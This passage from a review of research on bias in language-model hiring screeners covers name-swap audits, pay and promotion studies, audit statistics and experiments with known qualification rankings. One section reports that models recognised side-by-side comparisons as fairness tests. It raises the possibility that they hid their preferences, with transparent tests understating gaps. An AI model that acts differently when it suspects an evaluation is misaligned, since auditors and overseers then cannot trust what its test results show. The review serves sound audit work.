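| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 is the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. Its preference for White names was about as large as that of the recruiters in the field experiment of Kline, Rose and Walters. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names and the other four had no clear gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are weak enough that they could easily be due to chance, given that the researchers tested 14 models. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, though Gemma's gap is also too small to remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of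 tests.

Most of these gaps are small. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed only about 22% of men and 28% of women, although the candidates were identical except for their names. That is an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap on either trait. Changing the name still changed its decision in 1,775 of the race pairs (7.4%), more often than for GPT-3.5. But 871 of those decisions favoured the White name and 904 the Black name, so the effects almost cancelled out (χ² is about 0.6). An auditor could test whether race plays a part in these changes by running pairs with two White names. If the decisions differ just as often, the model is probably reacting to small changes in the text rather than to race, though applicants could still lose interviews because of how their names are spelled.

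### How much of the reversal depends on GPT-3.5

The claim that the direction reversed between generations depends on a single older model, and other researchers who tested GPT-3.5 got different answers.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a large language model score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each résumé's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions, then assigned a name at random, so that the groups would be equally qualified on average. This method needs far more applications than the paired résumés it replaces, but with 361,000 the groups are very well matched.

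| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Women and men | Black and White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Yes or no to a phone interview | Men favoured | White applicants favoured |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 for a teaching job | Women rated higher | Black applicants rated higher |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 for an entry-level job | Women scored higher | Black women scored higher than White women, Black men lower than White men |

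OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, which could be part of the explanation. Gao, Jiang and Yan date their version to May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. But updates can't be the whole explanation, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits that gave résumés to the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found neither. The task and the files evidently affect the results a lot, at least for this model.

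Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They tested eight models in 2024 and 11 in the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), including several from 2023. The models generally rated women somewhat higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants somewhat higher than White ones. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cutoffs.

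They also varied the test on GPT-3.5 by rewording the instructions, leaving out the interviews, moving the job to a mostly White school district in West Virginia, and telling the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination. The pattern persisted each time. So for this task there was no reversal to explain, because some models from 2023 already leaned towards women and minority applicants.

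An and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's scores depended on the combination of race and sex. Compared with White men, on a 100-point scale, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are small, but if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants, Black women's chances of an interview rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's fall by 1.4. An auditor who had compared only Black with White applicants would have found an average difference of 0.07 points and probably concluded that race hardly mattered. Gao, Jiang and Yan report race and sex separately, so their tables could hide a similar pattern.

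An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o and three other models from 2024. All of them favoured women, and many of the five models tested were biased against Black men. This is hard to reconcile with a general shift in favour of Black applicants in 2024. Gaebler and colleagues also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their tests on teaching applications.

The evidence seems solid that recent models tend to favour women when they assess applications. In the largest paired experiment, the newer models slightly favour Black applicants or show no clear racial gap, but other tests of models from the same period give conflicting results for Black men.

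### Promotions, layoffs and pay

Employers could also use these models to make decisions about current employees, but there is much less evidence about those decisions. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 situations. In half of them, the person chosen gets something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in the other half, the person chosen ends up worse off, for example by being laid off or evicted.

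The two people in a pair have different documents, such as two managers' evaluations, so Rozado presented every pair twice, with the male and female labels swapped. A model that ignores the labels will tend to choose the same document both times, and so choose the man once and the woman once.

For the good outcomes, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, so in at least 12.8% of pairs they would be expected to choose whichever document had the woman's name. (If the woman wins whichever way the names are assigned in a share w of pairs, and the man does in a share m, women win 50% + (w − m)/2 of the choices, so w − m is 12.8%.) Promotions were among the situations with a statistically significant preference for women. Removing the line that stated each person's sex, but leaving the names, reduced the women's share only to 54.1%.

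For the bad outcomes, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, and for layoffs the difference between men and women was not significant. If the models favoured women in general, they should have laid off men more often. An employer therefore can't assume that a model's behaviour in promotions will carry over to layoffs, even though both decisions might be based on the same evaluations.

Ethnicity had much less effect. The models chose White people very slightly less often for good outcomes, and the difference disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity. The order of the documents mattered more than either trait, since the models chose the person presented first 57.2% of the time when the outcome was good.

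Three features of the study limit how much we can conclude from the promotion result. Language models wrote all the evaluations. The design forces a choice even between two people who are almost equally good, so a slight preference can decide the result. Promotion was also only one of 24 situations. Still, 56.4% is a larger tilt than almost anything in the yes-or-no experiments.

Men have the advantage in estimates of pay. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

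The men's and women's files differ in more than the name. The women's files contain words such as "empathetic" and the men's contain words such as "decisive", because people tend to describe women and men that way. To separate the effect of these words from the effect of stated gender, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each set of words with both a male and a female name, title and pronouns.

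When the wording was fixed and the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male name line raised the estimate by $911 for Mistral, $1,171 for Llama and $1,208 for DeepSeek, but had no clear effect for GPT-4o-mini. When the models acted as the senior expert, the male name line clearly raised only Llama's estimates. The male-coded words raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

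A DeepSeek model favoured women when it decided who should get an interview, and another gave men higher salaries. This difference may be due more to the question than to the model version. Answering "What would this person earn?" partly means predicting pay in a labour market where men earn more, so a model could accurately give men higher figures without preferring them. An employer who used those figures to set pay would pass the existing gap on to new employees. Asking the same model both what the person would earn and what the employer should pay would show whether the question explains the difference.

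Haim and colleagues also found bias against women and racial minorities when they asked GPT-4 and other models for advice in situations such as negotiating the price of a car. Across 42 prompts, the advice was worse for names associated with these groups, and worst for names associated with Black women.

### Whether post-training shifted the direction

Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that language models first learn a preference for White applicants from human writing. They think post-training then pushes the models past neutrality, and that developers have since learned to make this correction more precisely. OpenAI's models fit this account well, moving from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and then to about zero in 2026. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues list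 post-training as one of two likely causes, along with training text that overrepresents certain social views.

This is plausible, since developers train models to avoid discriminatory answers and could easily overcorrect. But none of these researchers compared a model before and after post-training, and the indirect evidence is weaker than it looks.

Gao, Jiang and Yan report that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, as one would expect if both gaps had the same cause, but this pattern depends entirely on GPT-3.5. The correlation across their 13 models with both results is about 0.3, and without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in favour of women but no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and only a modest one in favour of women.

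The return to neutrality also appears mostly in OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026, still favoured Black names by 1.60 and 1.04 points. Successive models from one company differ in size and training text as well as in post-training. Rozado adds that developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, which could pass on a preference unintentionally.

Another result suggests that post-training makes a difference. HR Dive reports on an experiment by Kyra Wilson and a colleague in which the models preferred résumés with typically White names in 85% of cases, and those with typically female names in 11%. These were embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers so that their similarity can be measured. Because they don't answer questions as chat models do, the usual training in how to answer fairly may have had little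 influence on them. But they were also doing a different task from chat models, which alone could explain the result.

The most direct test would be to run the same pairs through one model before and after post-training. Meta has published both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap of the 14. The earlier version doesn't reliably follow instructions, but an auditor can measure the probability it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word after an application. If the earlier version favours White names and the later one favours Black names, post-training caused the reversal in that model. If both favour Black names to the same degree, the cause must be in the pretraining text.

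Even a clear result would not show which part of post-training was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to post-train two copies of a small model identically, except for including examples about discrimination in only one copy's training, and then run the name-swap experiment on both.

### What changing the name leaves out

A name-swap experiment isolates the effect of the name for the files and instructions tested. The two applications are otherwise identical, so only the name can explain a consistent gap between their results. Real applicants also differ in other ways, so the gap between groups of real applicants may differ from the gap in the test.

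The impact ratios hardly changed when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real Texas applications. This is not very surprising, because the name-swap experiments had found effects of only a few points. Any remaining gap between the groups must come from the rest of the application. It could reflect real differences in qualifications, or the model could be marking down features because they are typical of one group.

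The second possibility is real because the blinded files still contain information about race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict applicants' race and sex, and in the published version of their paper it did about as well with the blinded files as with the full ones. A past job or a way of speaking can be enough to reveal them. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes evidence that human employers also infer sex from the wording of résumés without names. A zero gap in a name-swap experiment therefore can't rule out that a screener uses this information unfairly, though none of this proves that it does.

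The salary experiment found an effect that a test of names alone would miss. For GPT-4o-mini, changing the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect, but replacing words like "empathetic" with words like "decisive" raised the estimated salary by 1% to 1.5%. Whether that is discrimination depends partly on whether the words describe something relevant to the job. "Technical lead" and "people manager" might, and Keita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their phrases could count as qualifications.

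The experiment also doesn't measure whether the screener judges qualifications well. Gaebler and colleagues looked through their models' ratings informally and found them reasonable, since the top-rated applicants generally had more experience and gave more polished answers, but they did not test this. In any name-swap experiment, a screener that gave every applicant a 3 would have a gap of exactly zero, and one that chose at random would have a gap of zero on average. To detect such screeners, the auditor needs pairs in which one candidate is better qualified than the other.

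## How the design of the test changes the result

One audit of GPT-3.5 found that it favoured men, and two others found that it favoured women. The auditors used different job applications and asked different questions, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. To find out, someone has to keep the models and job applications fixed and change only the test.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for charitable help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that suggested different races and sexes. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated one request at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked several requests side by side. If hiring works the same way, much of the disagreement between audits comes from the format of the question.

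Auditors can also reach different verdicts on the same models depending on which quality they ask about. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models judged people from a name and two bland sentences, such as "Routine suits me fine." Hireability was the only quality tested on which the models consistently favoured minority names.

### Three formats in hiring

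Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's result carries over to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took 12 invented applications from the collection that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) published with *AgentFairBench*, another fairness test, and put 40 different names on each. The models gave ratings, yes-or-no decisions, and rankings of four that allowed ties.

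Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons before collecting any data. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in each field and format. With 36 tests at the 5% level, an auditor should expect about two false alarms even if no gaps exist, so they applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. None of the 36 gaps was statistically significant after the correction.

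These are the results for Black and White names in hiring, where positive numbers favour Black names:

| Format | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no to an interview | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four, first sample | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Ranking of four, larger sample | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

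The rating gap points the same way as Lukk's, at about half the size. Nothing in the ranking suggests a penalty.

### Finding no gap and showing that a gap is small

A test can fail to find a gap because the screener is fair or because the test is too small. The first ranking sample was too small to tell these apart, since its interval includes both zero and a penalty of 0.067 positions, the largest that Lukk found in ranking.

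To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin m, the smallest gap that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out gaps of that size in both directions. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole of the range

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

lies between −m and +m. Vohra and Ravikiran set m at 0.067 positions and added 3,000 more rankings. The estimate was then 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a range from −0.036 to 0.052. So they could conclude that any gap between Black and White names in these hiring rankings was smaller than 0.052 positions. (They decided to enlarge the sample after seeing the first result, which they disclose.)

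For ratings, the margin was 0.09 points and the range ran from about 0.01 to 0.084. Taken alone, this result suggests that a gap exists but is smaller than the margin.

A gap of 0.084 points may still be too large. The gap in average ratings equals the sum of the gaps in pass rates at the four cutoffs (2 or more, 3 or more, 4 or more, and 5). A gap of 0.084 could therefore mean 2.1 percentage points at every cutoff, about as large as the racial gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among big employers, though in the opposite direction. It could also mean 8.4 percentage points at the one cutoff the employer uses and no gap at the others. The margin came from a study of charity, and nobody had asked how large a gap would matter to a job applicant.

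The yes-or-no result is more reassuring because it rules out an average gap much larger than half a percentage point. But it comes from only 12 job applications. A name mostly changes decisions about borderline candidates, and 12 applications may include few of those. The result is also an average over five models. If one favoured Black names by a percentage point and the other four had no gap, the average would be 0.2 points, which is just inside the interval.

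The ranking result is also limited. Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions was for Asian names, but the equivalence test compared Black names with White ones. In lending and triage, the ranking samples could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could easily have missed a penalty of Lukk's size.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly distinguishable from zero. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. So the analysis can detect the larger gaps, but this check doesn't show that it could detect a gap as small as the ones in dispute.

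The same caution applies to one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own conclusions. In an automated workflow, a model often answers by calling a function, a small piece of software that records the decision, and they write that this "changes nothing". For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap with function calls was 1.5 percentage points in favour of Black names, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap of four points in favour of Black names.

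*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026), a wider audit covering 29 models and 177 occupations, did find an advantage for women and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates. These patterns were weak in models that had only been pretrained on text and stronger after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make models behave as their developers want. This is some of the best evidence so far that post-training produced the preference for women and Black applicants.

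A model can also hire groups at similar rates while processing their candidates differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. But the researchers found patterns of activity inside the models that track a candidate's expertise, and these patterns did differ between groups. Strengthening or weakening them changed who was hired, so a different set of candidates or a stricter cutoff might turn the internal difference into a gap in hiring, though the experiment doesn't show that it would.

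### Order and the mix of files

The order in which candidates are listed shouldn't affect their ranking, but the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standardised units this advantage was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap between groups. The difference between those two numbers is too uncertain to conclude that order matters more than race or sex.

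An auditor can remove this effect by rotating the candidates so that each group comes first equally often. But if an employer lists applicants alphabetically and one group's surnames tend to come early, that group consistently gets the advantage, and an audit that used only rotated lists would miss it.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a racial gap that came from the way their schedule assigned names to applications. When they reworded the rating instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for applications with White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

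### Tests that models recognise

When four applications differ only in the applicants' names, a model can recognize the comparison as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. For these comparisons, the models always chose a fairness test from a list of possible purposes, and without a list they still described 89% of the comparisons as fairness tests. The models also ranked all four candidates equally every time, so the comparisons produced no estimate of any preference.

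The experiment can't show whether the models tied the candidates because they recognised the test and hid their preferences, or because a tie is the sensible answer to four equally good applications. Recognition and identical files always came together. The models also tied every time when the four files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described 89% of those comparisons as fairness tests too.

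To disguise a test, the auditor compares applications of different quality and rotates the names, so that each group gets the strong and weak files equally often over many comparisons. No single request then looks like an audit. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose, the models described only 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests. When they chose from a list of purposes, they picked fairness for 70%, but they also picked it for 74% of comparisons in which the names did not vary by race or sex, apparently because listing "a test of fairness" as an option suggests that answer.

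In Lukk's study, when the models divided $10,000 between people asking for help, the racial gap was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. The models may have split the money more evenly when the prompt was recognisable as a test. Or a small preference may have had more effect when the requests differed, because an equal split was no longer the obvious answer. In both cases, the transparent test understated the gap that would appear among realistic requests.

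If a model treats a recognisable test differently from ordinary work, an even result in the test is no evidence that it treats applicants evenly in use. The problem is less serious for the name-swap experiments that show the model one application at a time, because it never sees the other version. When asked openly, none of the five models described any single application as a fairness test. But a bare application can be unrealistic in other ways. Morla and colleagues cite a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions against bias stop working once a hiring task includes realistic detail.

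### Models that act in several steps

An employer may let a model look up more information about an applicant or discuss the case with a second model, and each added step could enlarge a small bias. Every condition in *AgentFairBench* involves only one request to the model, so despite its name, it does not test this. In some conditions, the instructions tell the model to reason step by step, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer. In another, the model may ask for one more piece of information, but it never receives any.

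Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models. The gaps did not grow steadily as the instructions became more elaborate, though the researchers say their test was too small to rule out such a pattern. The result is also limited evidence about systems that actually take several steps, where a web search, for example, could return different pages for different names. An auditor of such a system would have to run all the steps and compare the final decisions.

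The study is more useful for a statistical mistake that Morla and colleagues found in their own earlier draft. They had measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores across six groups, and compared it with the difference between two runs of the same application. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected ratio is

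2.534σ ÷ 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

even when the group makes no difference. The fair comparison is with the spread across six runs of the same application. This correction reduced the number of combinations of model, field and instructions with more spread than noise from 32 to 10, out of 40.

Even a spread too small to stand out from the noise can also favour the same groups each time. To check for this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each application and measured how often chance produced group averages as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for the number of tests, four combinations were statistically significant, all in hiring. In all four, White men had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

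Small differences in scores can still matter near a cutoff. In one of the four cases, the model advanced 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, for an impact ratio of 0.77. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 invented applications. With only the first 12, the same number Vohra and Ravikiran used per field, none of the four effects was significant.

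### Style and dialect as cues

A name is a weak cue to a person's background, and a screener that reads cover letters is also exposed to writing style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) reports a test of how writing style affects decisions on consumer complaints about financial companies. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest the writer's age, education, social class and type of neighbourhood, with instructions to keep every fact. Three automated systems then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

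On 1,000 complaints Priest held back for the final test, the systems slightly favored writing styles that suggested older, college-educated or better-off writers. No gap between groups in how often they paid money exceeded half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, so wording changed the outcome for some individuals even though it barely changed any group's average.

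The systems' decisions did depend on the content of the text, even though the gaps between groups were small. Changes to relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, affected decisions 49 to 387 times as strongly as changes of style. But the rewrites sometimes changed the facts by accident. Two other models compared the originals with the rewrites and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of cases, but decisions also differed between rewrites that neither model had flagged.

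An employer could try rewriting every application in one plain style before scoring it. When applied to complaints instead of job applications, this method cut the education gap by 94% and the class gap by 87% for GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. Hiring adds another difficulty because writing can be a qualification, as it is for an editor but usually not for a warehouse worker.

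Results for dialect depend on the form of the question. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence in African American English and one in standard American English. When the models had to choose between two jobs for the speaker, dialect made little difference. When they could name any job, they more often suggested musician or construction worker for the African American English sentences, and teacher or journalist for the others. Fifteen pairs are too few for precise estimates, but a two-way choice could miss a stereotype that an open question reveals.

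### Stereotypes that form during use

The tests described so far look for preferences that a model already has. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can also form new ones as they work. Their models acted as hiring consultants in an invented city whose residents come from four villages. For each of 40 openings, one person from each village applied, and the model had no other information about the applicants. After each choice, the model was told whether the person was a good fit, and it earned a point if so.

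The computer drew each outcome at random with the same chance of success, so the villages did not differ in ability. The models still sorted the villages into different kinds of work. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, they did so 65% more strongly than people who had played a similar game. Newer models segregated the villages more than older models did, although they do better on standard bias tests.

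*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, an earlier study of people, explains how inaccurate stereotypes can form. If the first choice works out well, people have little reason to try the alternatives, so they don't discover that the others are just as good.

A simple rule shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a recruiter keeps hiring from one village for a type of job until a hire fails. With 40 openings across four types of job, each type comes up about ten times. If 90% of hires succeed, the chance that the first nine all succeed is 0.9⁹, or 39%, in which case one village gets all ten jobs. If only 10% succeed, the recruiter switches villages after almost every hire. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, GPT-4o's choices became almost as even as random ones. With more realistic success rates, much of the segregation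 came back.

A one-shot test can't detect segregation that arises as the model learns from outcomes, because the model has none to learn from at the first decision. A longer test can also miss it if the auditor only looks at each village's average over many runs. Different villages end up in the better jobs in different runs, so these averages may look fair even if every run was heavily segregated. The auditor has to measure the segregation within each run and then average those measurements. Random choices also produce some segregation over 40 openings, so the auditor should compare the result with the same average from simulated random choices.

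How much this matters for an employer depends on whether its screener can learn from earlier hires. A screener that starts afresh with every applicant can't, but one that keeps notes or receives performance reports could. Real applications also contain much more than a group label. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, most models relied less on ethnicity when they were also given each person's age and education.

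Offering the models a bonus for variety worked much better than telling them to be fair, which helped only somewhat. The bonus was 1 ÷ (1 + the number of people from the new hire's group already hired for that type of job), so it shrank with each further hire from the same group. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would.

### What a credible audit needs

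- The auditor should use the employer's own question, answer format and cutoff, because Lukk's models favoured minorities in one format and penalised some of them in another.
- Before the test, the auditor should state the largest acceptable gap in selection rates and use enough varied applications to rule out anything larger. Half a percentage point across 12 files is a weak guarantee.
- A planted gap of about that size should show up in the analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran's check worked at 0.25 but not at 0.10.
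- Side-by-side comparisons should use different applications, since the models tied whenever the files were equally good. Each group needs equally strong files and equal turns in first place.
- The auditor should compare a spread across six groups with the noise across six repeated runs, to avoid the false ratio of 2.25.
- The report should state how often a decision changes as well as the gap between groups, and cover writing style as well as names, because Priest found unstable decisions behind very small gaps.
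- If the screener remembers earlier hires, the auditor should test whole sequences of decisions and measure the segregation in each one, as the four villages require.

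## Experiments in which the better-qualified candidate is known

An audit that follows all of this advice can still pass a screener that gives every applicant the same score, so the auditor also needs candidates whose ranking by qualifications is known beforehand. These candidates also improve the test for discrimination, because the auditor can see whether belonging to a favored group makes up for a missing qualification.

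### The gap at each level of qualification

For two groups A and B, the qualification-conditional gap at qualification level q is

gap(q) = P(selected | A, q) − P(selected | B, q)

A positive gap favours group A. To get a single number for a pool of applicants, the auditor gives each level a weight w(q), with the weights adding up to 1:

average gap = sum over q of w(q) × gap(q)

The choice of weights matters, as a hypothetical pool shows.

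| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Selected from group B | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Share of group A's applicants | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of group B's applicants | 50% | 30% | 20% |

This screener selects 59% of group A and 30.5% of group B, a raw gap of 28.5 points. Weighted by group B's shares, the average gap is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, which is how much B's selection rate would rise if the screener treated B applicants like A applicants with the same qualifications. Weighted by group A's shares, the average gap is 8 points, which is how much A's rate would fall if the screener treated A applicants like equally qualified B applicants. The rest of the raw gap comes from the groups' different mixes of qualifications.

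Either average is legitimate, so auditors should say which they used. They should also report the gap at each level, because here all the unequal treatment falls on middling applicants. Gaps in opposite directions at different levels could also average to zero.

### How much extra qualification makes up for a gap

An exchange rate expresses a gap as the extra qualification that the disfavoured group needs. If that group is B, the exchange rate is the amount x for which

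P(selected | B, q + x) = P(selected | A, q)

If the selection rate rises in a straight line with qualification, x is simply the gap divided by the rise per unit of qualification.

The clearest example comes from lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). Across the leading models they tested, Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher to be approved as often as White applicants, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate.

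For GPT-4 Turbo alone, the approval figure was much larger. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, while a 61-point rise in credit score raised approval by 4.3 percentage points. At that rate, offsetting the gap would take about 120 more credit-score points (8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61).

That calculation assumes that credit scores matter equally for both groups, but they mattered more for Black applicants. The racial gap in approval was 8.5 percentage points at the average score of 715 and 13.3 points at a score of 654. Since every application appeared with every combination of race and score, these figures imply that 61 points of credit score raised approval by about 6.7 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.9 for White ones. A Black applicant with an average score would need about 77 more points to have the same chance of approval as a White applicant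 with an average score. The White applicant would have to lose about 270 points to have the same chance as the Black applicant, which is far outside the range tested. An exchange rate therefore needs a stated starting point and direction. It can also be large because the screener gives the qualification little weight.

In hiring, most of the recent tests find a slight preference for Black applicants or no clear gap, so the direction of the bias does not carry over. Bowen and colleagues stated race outright in their main experiment, run in April 2024, but they also found gaps when only names or cities suggested it. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

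### Résumés built in a known order

No single score ranks job applicants the way a credit score ranks borrowers. Castleman and colleagues get around this by building résumés that differ only in listed qualifications. They turn their definitions of "better qualified" and "equally qualified" into two axioms. A valid screener must prefer the better-qualified candidate (strict preference) and treat equally qualified candidates as equal (indifference).

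Each axiom has its own measure. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener chooses the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains, choosing neither candidate.

To build the pairs, Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions from the recruiting platform Greenhouse and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one to three of these produced a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one. For the equal pairs, the researchers had the base résumé reworded and gave the two copies different cues to race and sex, either through names or through something explicit, such as an award from an association for Black professionals. The full test had 6,809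 pairs.

The ranges in the table cover résumés written by two models, Claude and Gemini. The last two columns give discriminant validity for two of the jobs.

| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart | Equal pairs tied, software engineer | Equal pairs tied, nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |
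| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% | 93% |

Neither discriminant validity nor criterion validity is enough alone. A screener that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity but zero criterion validity. Llama 3.3 70B appears to do very well on equal pairs, but it abstains so readily that it misses about half of the better candidates when only one qualification separates the pair. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, usually picks someone even when the candidates are equal.

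For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, at least 84% of the errors on unequal pairs were abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate. The harm from an abstention depends on how the employer handles ties. If ties go to a recruiter, an abstention takes some of the recruiter's time, but if the system drops tied candidates, the better one loses an interview.

The larger and newer models generally did better, and all nine date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. But the test résumés were easier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues built pairs from real résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average. Models also did worse when the extra qualification appeared only in the opening summary.

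Some of the "errors" are debatable. In one pair, the stronger candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained. But the qualifications for the job included a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the seven models were right to abstain if the second candidate's work history counted as equivalent.

### When errors favour one group

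Castleman and colleagues use "over-assessment" for errors that benefit a particular candidate. In an unequal pair, the screener over-assesses the weaker candidate if it picks that candidate or abstains. In an equal pair, it over-assesses whichever candidate it picks.

Suppose an auditor gives a screener 200 unequal pairs, each with one candidate from group A and one from group B.

| | 100 pairs in which A is better | 100 pairs in which B is better |
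|---|---|---|
| Screener chooses the better candidate | 90 | 78 |
| Screener chooses the weaker candidate | 4 | 12 |
| Screener abstains | 6 | 10 |
| Over-assessment | 10%, in favour of B | 22%, in favour of A |

The screener's overall criterion validity is 84%, but its mistakes favour weaker A candidates more than twice as often as weaker B candidates. The same counts give the qualification-conditional gaps. Among the better candidates, the screener selects 90% from A and 78% from B, a gap of 12 points. Among the weaker candidates, it selects 12% from A and 4% from B, a gap of 8 points. Each group has as many better candidates as weaker ones, so the average gap is 10 points.

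In the actual experiment, Castleman and colleagues found fairly similar over-assessment rates in unequal pairs, from 39% for White men to 46% for Black women. These rates are hard to reconcile with the models' average error of about 16% across the whole test, so the ranking of the groups is probably more informative than the rates themselves.

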